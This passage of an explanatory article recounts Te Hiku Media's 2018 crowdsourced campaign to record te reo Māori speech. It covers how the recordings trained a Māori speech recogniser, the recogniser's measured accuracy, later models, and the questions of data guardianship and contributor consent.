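# Te Hiku Media's 2018 Kōrero Māori campaign to collect te reo Māori speech recordings

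## Why did a Māori radio station need people to read sentences aloud?

In February and March 2018, Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading sentences on a website. The Kōrero Māori campaign collected more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to train what it calls the first speech recogniser for te reo, and it holds them as a guardian rather than an owner.

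### The language and the station

After Britain claimed New Zealand in 1840, English gradually became the common language of the economy, and in 1867 the Native Schools Act required schools to teach Māori children only in English. Pupils who tried to speak te reo were shamed and even beaten, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Most Māori still spoke the language at the start of the twentieth century, but its use collapsed from the 1930s and after the Second World War, as the move to the cities broke up Māori communities. Within a generation, the share of Māori who spoke te reo fell from 90% to 12%.

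Someone in their nineties in 2016 was therefore a small child in the 1920s, before the worst of the decline, and could have learned the language at home. People who learn it as teenagers or adults often learn a single textbook version. Each iwi (tribe) has its own accent and idioms, which reflect local history, and a textbook includes little of this.

In the 1970s Māori activists began to fight the decline. They marched for te reo to have equal status with English and set up immersion schooling for children and classes for adults. The Māori Language Act made te reo an official language in 1987, and three years later the government began to fund iwi radio stations so that people could hear the language on air every day. By 2021 there were 21 stations. The revival had made real progress by the time of the campaign, though from a low base. According to RNZ's *Siri, kei te pēhea te āhua o te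 rangi?* (2018), the latest census found that 150,000 people could talk about everyday things in te reo.

Te Hiku Media (Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika) is one of these stations. It belongs collectively to five Far North iwi: Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. The station's journal article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) dates its founding to 10 December 1990, but Te Hiku's 2019 press release on Scoop, *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*, gives 1991. Peter-Lucas Jones, who grew up in Kaitaia, became chief executive in 2012. His partner Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian trained in engineering and physics, moved north with him and took charge of the technology. Suzanne Duncan, the chief operating officer, planned the campaign with them.

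The station began recording people's voices long before the work involved computers. Its staff set up tape recorders, and later video cameras, at important community events such as the opening of an ancestral house or a discussion about founding a Māori-language school. One programme, *Te Hāora o te Reo*, consisted of interviews with elders from across the district, and the topic mattered less than the way the elder spoke. The archive includes Jones's grandmother, Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late nineteenth century.

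Sources differ on how much of this material there is. Te Hiku's abstract for *Kōrero Māori*, a University of Cambridge seminar talk, describes thousands of hours of stories, mostly from native speakers. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a blog post from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports about 1,000 hours from native speakers and mentions more recent material from second-language learners. The lower figure is more specific and probably the safer guide to how much elders' speech the archive holds. Both amounts are far more than a small radio station could transcribe by hand.

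### How the archive led to a bottleneck

On 30 May 2013 elders and other native speakers met at Mahimaru Marae, a communal meeting ground of Ngāi Takoto, to discuss the station's future direction. They passed two resolutions that moved it towards digital technology. In Waatea News' *Papa Reo digital vision wins science fund backing* (2019), Jones traced the speech project back to that meeting. He said native speakers over 75 had discussed the future of te reo on Māori radio there.

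A practical reason to put the archive online was that about 84% of the five iwi's members live outside the Far North, so most of them cannot learn the local form of te reo from neighbours and grandparents. A digital library would at least let them listen to elders, living and dead, from anywhere. The iwi gave Jones permission to create one. He and Mahelona did not want to upload the recordings to Facebook or YouTube, whose terms would have given the companies rights over them, so Te Hiku built its own platform and launched it in 2014. The station also digitised thousands of hours of old audio.

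Learners can play a digitised tape, but they cannot search it or look up a word they missed until someone transcribes it. Te Hiku tried this on a small scale with a project called Te Reo o Te Kāinga, "the language of home". Staff transcribed video interviews with elders, tagged phrases peculiar to the region and added notes explaining them. The Pulitzer Center describes what seems to be the same work. In its account, the speakers were in their nineties, and each interview had a transcript beside it where learners could hover over an expression to see its meaning.

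The results were useful, but the work was very slow. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* calls the transcription "laborious" and concludes that the large archive needed another solution. The project lacked people more than time, because transcribing an elder's conversation means following fast, idiomatic, regional speech, and few people knew te reo well enough to do it.

Mahelona, thinking of voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, began to look at automatic speech recognition, software that turns speech into text. Even an imperfect recogniser could help, because a fluent speaker could correct its rough draft of an interview instead of typing every word. The same few experts would then transcribe much more of the archive.

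No such recogniser existed for te reo, and the same shortage made one hard to build. A recogniser of this kind learns from "labelled" data, which pairs each recording with the exact words spoken in it. During training, the software transcribes a recording, and a program compares the result with the correct words and adjusts the software to bring the two closer. After enough recordings, it can transcribe speech it wasn't trained on. The comparison is only possible if somebody already knows the correct words for each recording.

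Te Hiku had a great deal of recorded speech but very few matching transcripts. It wanted a speech recogniser because too few experts were available to transcribe the recordings, but training one required transcripts. A handful of examples would not be enough, since developers typically train English recognisers on thousands of hours of speech. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, name the supply of digitised, labelled data as a primary challenge for indigenous communities that want this technology, which fits the station's experience. Software was less of an obstacle because good tools were already free.

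### Starting from the text

To avoid having to transcribe recordings, Te Hiku would start with written sentences, show them on a screen, and ask people to read them aloud. Each reading would produce a recording already paired with its text. Training software can use these pairs just as it uses transcribed recordings.

The change also let people help who could not have transcribed recordings, and this was probably the more important gain. Beginning and intermediate speakers of te reo were plentiful, and Pulitzer Center reports that they could read words aloud better than they could recognise them in a recording. A second-year student who sees the question in RNZ's headline, *kei te pēhea te āhua o te rangi?* ("what is the weather like?"), can say it more or less correctly without knowing every word, because te reo has a regular spelling that marks long vowels with a bar. If the same student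 heard an elder say it in passing, in the accent of an unfamiliar district, they would have to work out where each word begins and which vowels are long. If the elder used a local idiom instead, they might not understand it at all.

Choosing the sentences also let Te Hiku control which sounds and words the software learned from. The team designed the set to cover the full range of sounds in te reo. Transcribing archived interviews would not have given them this control, because a sound or word that is rare in the interviews stays rare no matter how many are transcribed.

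One drawback of this approach is that readers can stumble or mispronounce words. The recording then no longer matches the text, and using the pair would train the software on an error, so someone still has to check the recordings. Checking is much less work than transcribing, though, because the checker already has the sentence and only has to judge whether the recording matches it.

A deeper worry is that the readers were not the people Te Hiku ultimately wanted to transcribe. An elder telling a story to a friend does not sound like a student reading a sentence off a phone. Jones knew this before the campaign began, telling Waatea News in *Computers being taught te reo* (2017) that the speech patterns of native speakers differ markedly from those of second-language learners. A recogniser trained largely on learners might transcribe learners well but the archive badly. Reading aloud gave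 Te Hiku the pairs of speech and text it lacked, but it could not guarantee that the resulting system would transcribe the elders accurately, which would have to be tested.

The mismatch matters less for the project's other aim, getting te reo into everyday technology. Mahelona and Jones talked mostly about phones when they spoke to reporters during the campaign. Mahelona told Collins (2018), in *Te Hiku Media project teaching machines to speak te reo Maori*, that assistants such as Siri and Microsoft's Cortana could neither speak nor understand te reo, and that the language needed to be in these technologies to stay alive and relevant. Jones went further and told RNZ that te reo had no future outside the country's digital future. The people who would ask a phone for directions in te reo are largely the same sort of people who would read sentences on a website, so a collection of ordinary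 present-day voices, including those of learners, is close to ideal for them.

Digitising and transcribing the station's archive was an early aim of the project, although the 2018 coverage could make it seem like an afterthought. In November 2017, three months before the launch, Jones presented the project to a Māori digital forum in Auckland and began with the archive. He already planned to ask speakers to read short blocks of text.

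### Money and partners

By then he also had money from Ka Hao, a government fund for Māori digital technology. The government had refused to set aside for Māori any of the radio spectrum needed for fourth-generation mobile networks, and it offered the $30 million fund as a consolation, as Waatea News' *$30m challenge to draw Maori to tech* (2017) recounts. Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, ran the fund with the business ministry. Most of the projects in its first round concerned skills, jobs and businesses, so a speech recogniser for te reo was an unusual project for it to support.

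Government reports indicate that Te Hiku's grant was approved in June 2017, although *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* dates it to 2018 and the 2019 press release on Scoop has "from 2017/2018". Te Puni Kōkiri's *Minister's report in relation to Non-Departmental Appropriations* (2017) records 170 first-stage applications and the approval of 20 of them in June 2017, and it mentions tools that let computers "listen to and speak te reo Māori" among their purposes. Te Puni Kōkiri's *Ministers' Report in relation to non-departmental appropriations* (2018) lists exactly 20 recipients, including Te Hiku, which was approved for $250,632 for "Te Reo speech recognition" and received $188,132 of that in the year to June 2018. The next funding round had opened by then, but no applications had been confirmed, so Te Hiku's grant must be one of the 20 approved in June 2017.

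The later date probably comes from confusion with another Ka Hao grant to Te Hiku. Te Puni Kōkiri's *Ministers' Report in relation to non-departmental appropriations* (2019) lists that grant as $250,000, paid in full in 2018/19. The two sums are nearly identical, but the second was paid after the campaign ended, so it cannot have funded the campaign.

The June 2017 date also helps establish the order of events. Te Hiku's article dates Te Reo o Te Kāinga to 2017 and presents the grant as a response to the slow transcription that project revealed. If so, transcription must have started before Te Hiku applied for the grant. This is consistent with the Pulitzer Center's account, which says the interviews began in 2016.

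Te Pūnaha Matatini, a research centre that supported the project, gives a different account of its origin. In the summer of 2016–17, it and Te Hiku jointly paid for several student internships. One intern, Jamie Chow, spent ten weeks building tools to show the station's staff who was using their website and what they watched. Te Pūnaha Matatini reports that this work led to conversations about the lack of digital tools for te reo, and that Kōrero Māori grew out of those conversations. This is compatible with the account that starts with the elders' interviews, since the station had a transcription problem and was talking to researchers at about the time it would have been looking for a solution.

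During the project, Te Hiku brought in Dragonfly Data Science, a Wellington company that specialises in machine learning and statistics, as its technical partner to help develop the speech tools. On 24 February 2018, when the website was already open to the public, Mahelona told Collins that the team was still deciding how to teach the computers. The team could reasonably collect recordings before choosing a method, since recordings paired with text are useful for training almost any speech recogniser.

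## How was the campaign run, and how much speech did it collect?

Te Hiku first collected speech in person. Staff explained the project to elders and asked them to come to the station to read phrases aloud. Mahelona told NVIDIA that the elders' support was very important, as were their voices, because the station wanted to transcribe speech like theirs. But the visits "didn't scale". The software needed far more speech than a few elders could record in Kaitaia, and it also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. The team therefore ran a public campaign through koreromaori.com, a website where people could record themselves.

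### Reading and checking on the website

The site showed each visitor a sentence in te reo. They recorded themselves reading it, played the recording back and, if it sounded good, clicked save, and a new sentence appeared. One early user was Charmaine Soljak, a Northland radio announcer whom Collins interviewed. Soljak had enrolled in a three-year te reo course in 2015, after her five-year-old grandchild told her she had used a phrase incorrectly. The team needed many keen learners like her who had a few minutes to spare.

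Visitors could also check other people's recordings, giving a thumbs up if they thought the pronunciation was correct and a thumbs down if they didn't. Learners often share the same bad habits, so one student may approve a vowel that another has mispronounced. Experts in te reo also listened to recordings, which gave the team some protection against these errors.

Regional accents probably made the judging harder. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that native speakers in Northland commonly pronounce the written *wh* as *h*, so that *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*. Other speakers use a sound like an English *f*. A volunteer from another district who heard a Far North elder read *whakarongo* might have given a thumbs down to correct te reo. Nobody has reported whether or how often this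 happened.

Te Hiku had good reason to want both pronunciations, because software trained only on the *f* sound for *wh* may write nonsense when an elder says *hakarongo*. Training it on recordings of both, paired with the same written word, teaches it to treat them as one word. Leoni and colleagues, who work at Te Hiku, report that the Kōrero Māori recordings contain a lot of regional variation from around the country. The station used the recordings again years later, when a newer model began to make errors on this sound. In his 2018 appeal to the public, Mahelona talked about age and gender instead. He told Collins that people don't all sound the same, and that a machine trained on many kinds of voice will be better at recognising anyone's speech.

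Te Hiku's team chose the sentences to cover the sounds of te reo, but accounts of the campaign omit who wrote them, whether any came from existing books or broadcasts, and how many there were. The developers later tested the speech recogniser on sentences it had been trained on in other people's voices, so more than one person read at least some of them. This repetition helps software separate the sound of a word from the sound of a particular speaker, but it yields a narrower range of words than the same number of recordings could have covered.

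### The first three weeks

The campaign began on Facebook, almost certainly on 17 February 2018. Mahelona gave the launch day only as "Saturday" in Collins's article, which was published on Saturday 24 February. By the time the article appeared, the site had gained 400 new users and one hour of recordings since the launch.

The 400 people who signed up in the first week recorded an hour of speech in total, an average of nine seconds each, or fewer than two sentences. Most therefore recorded very little, and many probably recorded nothing. Mahelona thought the project needed about 200 hours for a good "acoustic model", the part of a recogniser that links sounds to letters or syllables. At five or six seconds per recording, that is roughly 130,000 saved sentences.

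By 8 March, when RNZ covered the project, the site had more than 33 hours of speech from more than 400 people. The hours had grown more than thirtyfold in twelve days, but the number of people had apparently hardly changed. This may be because Mahelona's earlier figure included everyone who had registered and RNZ's included only those who had recorded something, or because RNZ repeated an old headcount. If RNZ's figures are right, the average contributor had read for about five minutes, or around 50 sentences.

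Between the two news reports, the site collected a little under three hours of speech a day, which was respectable for a volunteer project but slow. At that rate, the team would have reached 200 hours in early May.

### The competition

To get more recordings, Jones, Mahelona and Duncan contacted every Māori community group they could find, including kapa haka troupes, which perform Māori song and dance, and waka ama teams, which race outrigger canoes. The group that submitted the most recordings would win a $5,000 grand prize. The Pulitzer Center reports that the contest became heated.

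Groups had some advantages over a Facebook audience. Someone who sees an appeal online may record two sentences and forget about it, as many of the first 400 users seem to have done. Members of a canoe team see each other at training, where somebody will probably ask how many sentences they have read. Kapa haka performers also had relevant practice, since they learn Māori lyrics and sing them for judges and audiences, whether or not they can hold a conversation in te reo.

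One contributor, Te Mihinga Komene, an educator who promotes digital technology to revitalise te reo, recorded 4,000 phrases. At the collection's average recording length, that is more than six hours of speech, not counting the time she spent playing recordings back and saving them. If she recorded them all during the ten-day competition, she averaged 400 a day.

The published accounts of the competition omit its opening and closing dates, its rules, the name of the winning group and how the site credited recordings to groups. The phrase "grand prize" suggests that there were smaller prizes too, but no account lists any. The accounts also don't mention any marae as an entrant or a venue, though marae would have been natural places for people to gather and record together.

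The most important missing detail may be whether recordings that failed the checks still counted towards a group's score. If they did, the prize for the most recordings gave groups a reason to hurry, and the people checking would have had to deal with any unclear recordings later.

Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, rated 17% of the Kōrero Māori recordings "poor", for reasons such as incorrect pronunciation. The percentage presumably comes from the 148 hours that people had reviewed by then, out of a collection that had grown to 505 hours. Because the collection included speech recorded after the competition, the percentage doesn't show whether the contest made people careless, but it suggests that a fair number of readings were bad enough to matter. Checking was also slow, since about 70% of the collection was still unreviewed four years after the campaign.

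### How much speech came in

Te Hiku has consistently reported collecting more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Duncan, Jones and colleagues (2019) gave this figure in their conference paper, *Kaitiakitanga*. It also appears in the abstract for the University of Cambridge seminar, and Mahelona and Jones repeated it in 2020. The fuller accounts differ more on the numbers of recordings and people.

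| Account | Hours | Recordings | People | Recordings per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's developers, describing their training data | over 300 | over 193,000 | 1,300 speakers | about 150 |
| Pulitzer Center | 310 | some 200,000 | roughly 2,500 | about 80 |
| NVIDIA | over 300 | over 200,000 | more than 2,500 sign-ups | about 80 |

The reported hours and recording counts roughly agree. The figure of 200,000 recordings may be 193,000 rounded up, or the developers may have left some recordings out of training. The developers' figures and the Pulitzer Center's both work out to about 5.6 seconds per recording, a plausible length for one short sentence.

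The headcounts are much further apart. One is nearly double the other, which rounding can't explain. The difference may be that NVIDIA reports more than 2,500 people who "signed up", whereas the developers counted speakers. Perhaps nearly half of those who registered never saved a usable recording. This is plausible because the campaign gained 400 new users in its first week but collected only one hour of speech.

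Shared accounts may also explain the difference. If members of a troupe shared one phone, the developers might have counted several people as one speaker, and 2,500 could be closer to the number who took part. It seems less likely that the larger figure dates from later in the project, because the number of people would have had to almost double while the number of recordings barely rose. The sign-up explanation seems the most likely, but Te Hiku has not published a breakdown that would confirm it.

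The average contributor read aloud for about seven minutes if 2,500 people took part, or about fourteen minutes if 1,300 did.

Averages may be misleading here, though. Komene's 4,000 phrases were about 2% of the collection, so 50 people who each recorded that many could have produced all of it. Te Hiku has not published how the recordings were distributed among speakers. The distribution matters for the software as well as the history, because 300 hours mostly from a few dozen enthusiasts would contain much less variety than 300 hours spread evenly over a thousand people.

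If the site already held 33 hours before the competition started, and the whole collection came to a little over 300 hours when the developers began training, the competition itself brought in about 270 or 280 hours. "More than 300 hours in ten days" would then be a slight exaggeration, because it includes speech from the earlier weeks. Alternatively, the competition may have already begun by 8 March, and the 33 hours were its first results. Without the missing dates, it is impossible to tell. In both cases, most of the speech came in after RNZ's report, and the team far exceeded its target of 200 hours.

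The site stayed in use after the competition, but collection slowed sharply. Mahelona reported 505 hours in 2022, so the project had gained nearly 200 hours in about four years, the amount the competition had collected in roughly a week. Mahelona gave the average length of a recording as 6.6 seconds, a second longer than in 2018. Te Hiku may have added longer sentences by then, or the average may cover only part of the collection.

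### Why did so many people take part?

The $5,000 prize was the obvious incentive, but it was small for the amount of work people did, equal to about 2.5 cents a recording. Only one group could win it, and a troupe of 40 sharing it equally would have got $125 each. $5,000 would still help a club pay for uniforms or travel, so the prize may have appealed more to groups than to their individual members.

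Rivalry probably motivated the groups more than the money did. People will work surprisingly hard to beat a neighbouring team, and kapa haka and waka ama groups already compete with one another. The Pulitzer Center's description of a heated contest fits this explanation, but it doesn't include scores that would show groups competing to overtake each other.

Te Hiku and its supporters put more weight on trust. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, the station names its relationship with Māori communities as one reason it succeeded in gathering data. Duncan and colleagues used the result to argue that language technology succeeds when an indigenous organisation leads the work. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, told the Pulitzer Center that only a Māori organisation could have done it. Komene said it mattered that Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings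 while contributors kept ownership of their own audio.

These people are close to the project, and Moses's claim is untested, since no university or technology company offered the same groups the same prize in 2018. Still, trust very likely mattered. The contributors were giving away recordings of their voices in a language that the state had once punished children for speaking, and it is hard to imagine them doing so as enthusiastically for a company they had never heard of.

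However, trust alone can't explain the timing, and something about the competition clearly made a difference. Te Hiku was the same iwi broadcaster in February as in March, asking for help with the same cause. It received at most a few hours of speech a day in the first weeks, about 28 hours a day during the competition, and about an hour a week afterwards.

The published figures don't separate the effects of the prize, the rivalry between groups and the direct approaches to those groups, because the team introduced all three in the same push. Direct contact might have brought in many people even without a prize, because they had not heard of the project before. News coverage may also have helped, since RNZ's report reached a national audience at about the time the pace of recording picked up. A reasonable guess is that trust made people willing to help, and the competition got them to do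 it sooner and to do more.

### The 2018 award

On 23 November 2018 Kōrero Māori won the New Zealand Community category at Ngā Tohu Reo Māori, the national Māori language awards. The Māori Language Commission, which runs the awards, chose 36 finalists from more than 150 nominations, the most since the awards began in 2004, according to Scoop's *Māori language champions celebrated at national awards* (2018). The supreme award went to Kupu, an app from the telecommunications company Spark and the Te Aka Māori Dictionary. Users point a phone at an object and the app gives them the Māori word for it.

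Earlier that week, Jones told Collins (2018), in *Whangārei Girls' High School and Te Hiku Media win at Māori Language*, that the nomination was a celebration of everyone who had been involved in the project. He said the *haukāinga* (home people) had led it, although academics and researchers usually lead work of this kind.

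## How well did the speech recogniser trained on the recordings work?

Te Hiku's first model got about one word in seven wrong when it transcribed people reading sentences on the campaign website. That was good enough for rough drafts, but the 2018 test didn't measure how accurately the model transcribed the elders' conversation in the archive.

### How DeepSpeech learned from the recordings

The team used DeepSpeech, free speech recognition software from Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser. DeepSpeech divides each second of a recording into about 50 slices, and a neural network estimates how likely each letter is in each slice. *Development of Automatic Speech Recognition for the Documentation of Cook Islands Māori* (Coto-Solano, Nicholas and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that works through the audio in both directions, so it can use the end of a word to help identify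 the beginning.

Most sounds last longer than one slice, so for *rangi* ("sky" or "weather") the network might produce something like *rr-aa-nn-g-ii*, where the dash means "no letter here". The software merges the repeated letters and deletes the dashes. Many strings reduce to the same word this way, so during training the software adds up the probabilities of every string that would give the correct sentence and adjusts the network to raise the total. Nobody has to mark where each letter begins, so the website's pairs of sentences and recordings were enough.

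Sound alone leaves some words in doubt. If a reader mumbles the end of a sentence about the weather, the network may slightly prefer *rani* to *rangi*. A separate language model helps with these cases. It learns from text, without any audio, which words tend to follow which, so it will have met *te rangi* many times and *te rani* probably never. DeepSpeech scores each candidate transcript roughly like this:

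score = log P(letters, given the audio) + α × log P(words) + a bonus for each word

The first term measures how well the letters fit the sound, and the second measures how plausible the words are as te reo. The bonus stops the software from favouring transcripts with too few words. A higher α gives the language model more influence, and Te Hiku set α to 2.

Te Hiku had only 10 to 20 megabytes of text for its language model, perhaps two to four million words. Two student interns helped to collect text for it in the summer of 2017–18, according to Te Pūnaha Matatini's *Te Reo Māori in New Zealand Parliament*. The text from Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, survives as Te Hiku Media's *Corpus of Te Reo derived from the New Zealand Hansard*. It consists of passages in which more than half the words are te reo, not counting words such as *he* that exist in both languages.

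Politicians' speeches were a convenient source of text, but they are formal, and an elder remembering a childhood in the Far North would use quite different words. The language model therefore probably helped least with speech like the elder's, which Te Hiku most wanted to transcribe. The developers planned to start the next stage of the project by enlarging the text collection.

### The 2018 test

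Developers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate. They count the words it got wrong, left out or added, and divide the total by the number of words the person said. *Kei te pēhea te āhua o te rangi* has eight words, so a transcript whose only mistake is *rani* for *rangi* has an error rate of 12.5%. Every error counts equally, whether the software left the bar off a long vowel or replaced somebody's name with a different word.

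Te Hiku's developers held back about 27,000 recordings, by their count 13% of the collection, and trained the model on the rest. Training took 18 hours on one rented Amazon cloud machine. The model's word error rate on the held-back recordings was 14.0%. PulseAugur's *Te Hiku Media builds ethical AI for Te Reo Māori transcription* reproduces a social-media post that gives the same result as "86% accuracy", which is the error rate subtracted from 100. The post dates the model to 2016, before the campaign had collected any recordings.

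The developers also reported error rates for two narrower tests. The rate was 13.8% on new sentences read by speakers from the training data, and 6.2% on sentences from the training data read by new speakers. New wording was much harder for the model than new voices. This is an encouraging sign about the range of voices the campaign collected, but the 6.2% rate makes the model look better than it was, because it had already learned those exact sequences of words from other readers.

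The overall rate is higher than both of these figures, so the test must have included other recordings on which the model did worse, most likely new sentences from new speakers. If half the test consisted of new sentences from known speakers and a quarter of known sentences from new speakers, the error rate on the remaining quarter would have to be about 22% to bring the average up to 14.0%. Te Hiku has not published the real proportions or the error rate for new sentences from new speakers. That rate matters most to ordinary users, because the model will normally not have been trained on their voices or their sentences.

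All the recordings were of people reading aloud, so the test did not include the hesitations, false starts, swallowed syllables and interruptions of conversation, or the noise on the station's older tapes.

### Kaituhi, Papa Reo and the Cook Islands

Te Hiku was nevertheless already using the model to speed up the transcription of native speakers in the archive, according to the University of Cambridge abstract, although nobody seems to have published how much time it saved. Harley (2025), in *Teaching the machines to speak*, traces the online transcription tool Kaituhi to the Kōrero Māori project and the partnership with Dragonfly. The tool drafts transcripts for people to correct, as Mahelona had hoped.

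In October 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku $13 million for Papa Reo, a platform for building language tools. This was about 52 times the grant that had paid for the speech recogniser. Papa Reo would start with te reo and later include New Zealand English and Pacific languages. Dragonfly Data Science's *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019) lists Cambridge's speech group, Mozilla's machine learning group and academics at Oxford among the collaborators. The funding runs for seven years from 2020, and Papa Reo was the only project from outside a university to win funding in its round, according to a media release from RNZ.

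Researchers working on Cook Islands Māori, a related Polynesian language with about 22,000 speakers, also used the te reo model. They had only an hour of transcribed speech, and a recogniser they trained on that hour alone had a word error rate of 64%. With help from Caleb Moses and Dragonfly, they then further trained Te Hiku's model, which already linked many similar sounds to letters, on the same hour.

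The median *character* error rate was 31%, meaning errors in nearly a third of the letters. Coto-Solano and colleagues call both results "encouraging but still far away from a practical documentation tool". It isn't clear that the te reo model helped much. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, and a 31% character error rate could easily mean that more than half the words were wrong.

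More transcription made a clearer difference. Over three years, the team transcribed about four hours of speech from ten people and trained new systems on it. The best had a word error rate of 18%. Another, which started from a general model of 54 languages, had a rate of 23%, but this rose to 46% when the team tested it on speakers who were not in its training data.

In 2018, Te Hiku's model handled new voices much better than the Cook Islands model did, probably in part because it was trained on 1,300 speakers instead of ten. The comparison is rough, since Te Hiku's new speakers were reading familiar sentences and the Cook Islands speakers were not. Still, it supports Mahelona's argument during the campaign that the software needed many kinds of voice.

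### A test with elders in it

Te Hiku later replaced DeepSpeech with Conformer, a newer type of neural network. Leoni and colleagues report that Te Hiku also increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000, and that the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The 14% result came from a different test, so the 27% figure does not mean that the model had got worse.

Duncan, Leoni and colleagues describe the newer test, Te Taumata, in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*. It contains more than 89,000 words from 37 speakers, mostly in interviews, conversations and community meetings. One part, "Native Sound", contains speech from four native speakers born before 1930, who learned te reo at home with little influence from English. One language expert wrote each transcript and a senior expert reviewed it.

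This is much closer to the original purpose. If the 27% figure is for the DeepSpeech model, as the paper's account of the "first iteration" suggests, that model made about twice as many errors on natural speech as on read sentences. The worry about training on people reading aloud was justified, at least for the early system. The campaign alone doesn't explain the later improvement, because Te Hiku had also changed the software and added transcribed archive recordings.

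Other published figures for the newer models are similar. NVIDIA reports 92% accuracy on te reo and 82% on speech that mixes te reo with English. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, these figures correspond to error rates of about 8% and 18%. The NZ Herald repeated the 92% figure in 2024, and Te Hiku doesn't appear to have published a newer one.

### How English broke the northern *wh*

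Te Hiku found that an average error rate can improve while the software gets worse at something its users care about. It learned this while trying to fix a fault in how the model transcribed interviews. The fault was that the model often stopped transcribing when a second person began to speak, and resumed only when the first speaker returned. The language specialists built a one-hour test from short radio news segments, which switch between a presenter and interview clips. The engineers then joined recordings of different people to train the model on more changes of speaker.

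The new model mostly fixed the fault, and its word error rate fell. But when the specialists read the transcripts, they found that it no longer reliably handled words in which Far North speakers pronounce *wh* as *h*. Earlier models had correctly transcribed *hakarongo* as *whakarongo*. The new one sometimes dropped the *w* and split the word, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which combines a word for a dance with a word for the front and makes no sense.

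The team suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English it had added to the training data so that the model could handle both languages. In English words such as "happy", an *h* sound nearly always corresponds to the letter *h*. Training on so many of these words may have weakened the link between the northern *h* and the written *wh*. *BuzzASR* (2026) makes it plausible that adding a second language would make the model less accurate. Across ten pairs of languages, none of which included te reo, training on both nearly always gave worse results than training on one. Te Hiku couldn't just remove the English, because many Māori speakers switch between the two languages as they talk.

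To restore the balance, the team added about 90 hours of the regionally varied Kōrero Māori recordings and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between te reo and English. The model recovered the northern *wh* well enough for the specialists to approve its release, and its overall error rate fell further. Because the team added both, the result doesn't show how much the campaign's recordings contributed to the recovery.

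The specialists had refused to release the model until this was fixed, even though its average score had improved. They were less concerned about another new error, in which the model confused *ko* and *kua* at the start of sentences, because either word was grammatical there. Word error rate counts both kinds of error equally. Five iwi own the station, and a recogniser that failed on their pronunciation would have been a poor result for them whatever its score.

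Te Hiku knows less about how well the model works on speech from other regions. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that Te Taumata leans towards Far North speech. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes how the Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound began working with Te Hiku that year to try the software on the archive's collection. The planned material included other dialects, song and recordings of uneven quality. The RNZ release also calls for a review of how the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use. The tools are likely to make mistakes on old names, since a language model tends to replace a name missing from its training data with something more common.

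### How do general-purpose models compare?

Large technology companies now offer models that transcribe te reo along with many other languages. Developers usually test them on FLEURS, a collection of recordings of people reading translated Wikipedia sentences in 102 languages. The newest results come from Shen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *FireRedAudio*, and an earlier set comes from ElevenLabs, a company that sells transcription. Both groups tested their own model against competitors and found that theirs was best.

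| Model | Word error rate on te reo (FLEURS) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v1 | 15.6% | ElevenLabs, 2025 |
| FireRedAudio | 17.8% | Shen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 26.9% | Shen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | Shen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 36.5% | ElevenLabs, 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.3% | ElevenLabs, 2025 |

These models still transcribe te reo far less accurately than English. On the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 3% of English words wrong, and FireRedAudio about 2.5%.

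Te Hiku's 8% or 10% can't be compared directly with the figures in this table, because it was measured on different recordings. FLEURS is also a poor test of te reo. Duncan and colleagues found only four speakers in the Māori portion, two of them with poor pronunciation, and beginner's errors in the translations. In one stretch of 15 words, the reader gets five wrong, such as saying *haehae* ("slash") instead of *hiahia* ("want"). A recogniser that wrote down exactly what this person said would have a word error rate of 33% on those words.

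Te Hiku's own model got steadily worse on FLEURS as it got better at transcribing the elders in Native Sound. The station accepted this, along with slightly worse results on younger first-language speakers and on mixed speech, because the elders were its priority.

There is less evidence about how general-purpose models handle natural speech in te reo. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tests several versions of OpenAI's Whisper on a nine-and-a-half-minute interview that moves between English, te reo and Chinese languages. The best version had a word error rate of 12.1%, but one multilingual interview is weak evidence of accuracy in te reo alone. It would be fairer to compare the newest models on Te Taumata, as Te Hiku did with earlier models from OpenAI and Meta. Only Te Hiku can easily do this, because it does not release the benchmark.

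## What did contributors agree to, and who may use their recordings?

People who visited the campaign site in 2018 could easily find out what the recordings were for. In Collins's report for the Northern Advocate, Mahelona said that every sentence they saved would teach machines the sounds of te reo. Te Mihinga Komene, who recorded 4,000 phrases, told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku had offered to look after contributors' recordings as *kaitiaki*, or guardians, "but you still own your audio".

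Komene was speaking about four years after the campaign and may have remembered the promise as neater than it was. The gist is probably right, though, because Te Hiku had already kept its archive off Facebook and YouTube for much the same reason, and it titled its 2019 conference paper on the project *Kaitiakitanga*, or "guardianship".

The exact terms on the site in 2018 are much less clear, because Te Hiku doesn't seem to have published them in its papers. Duncan and colleagues attached a checklist to their 2024 paper, in which the conference asks researchers to include any instructions they gave to volunteers. They marked the question "not applicable", which is defensible because the paper was about a test set taken from the archive.

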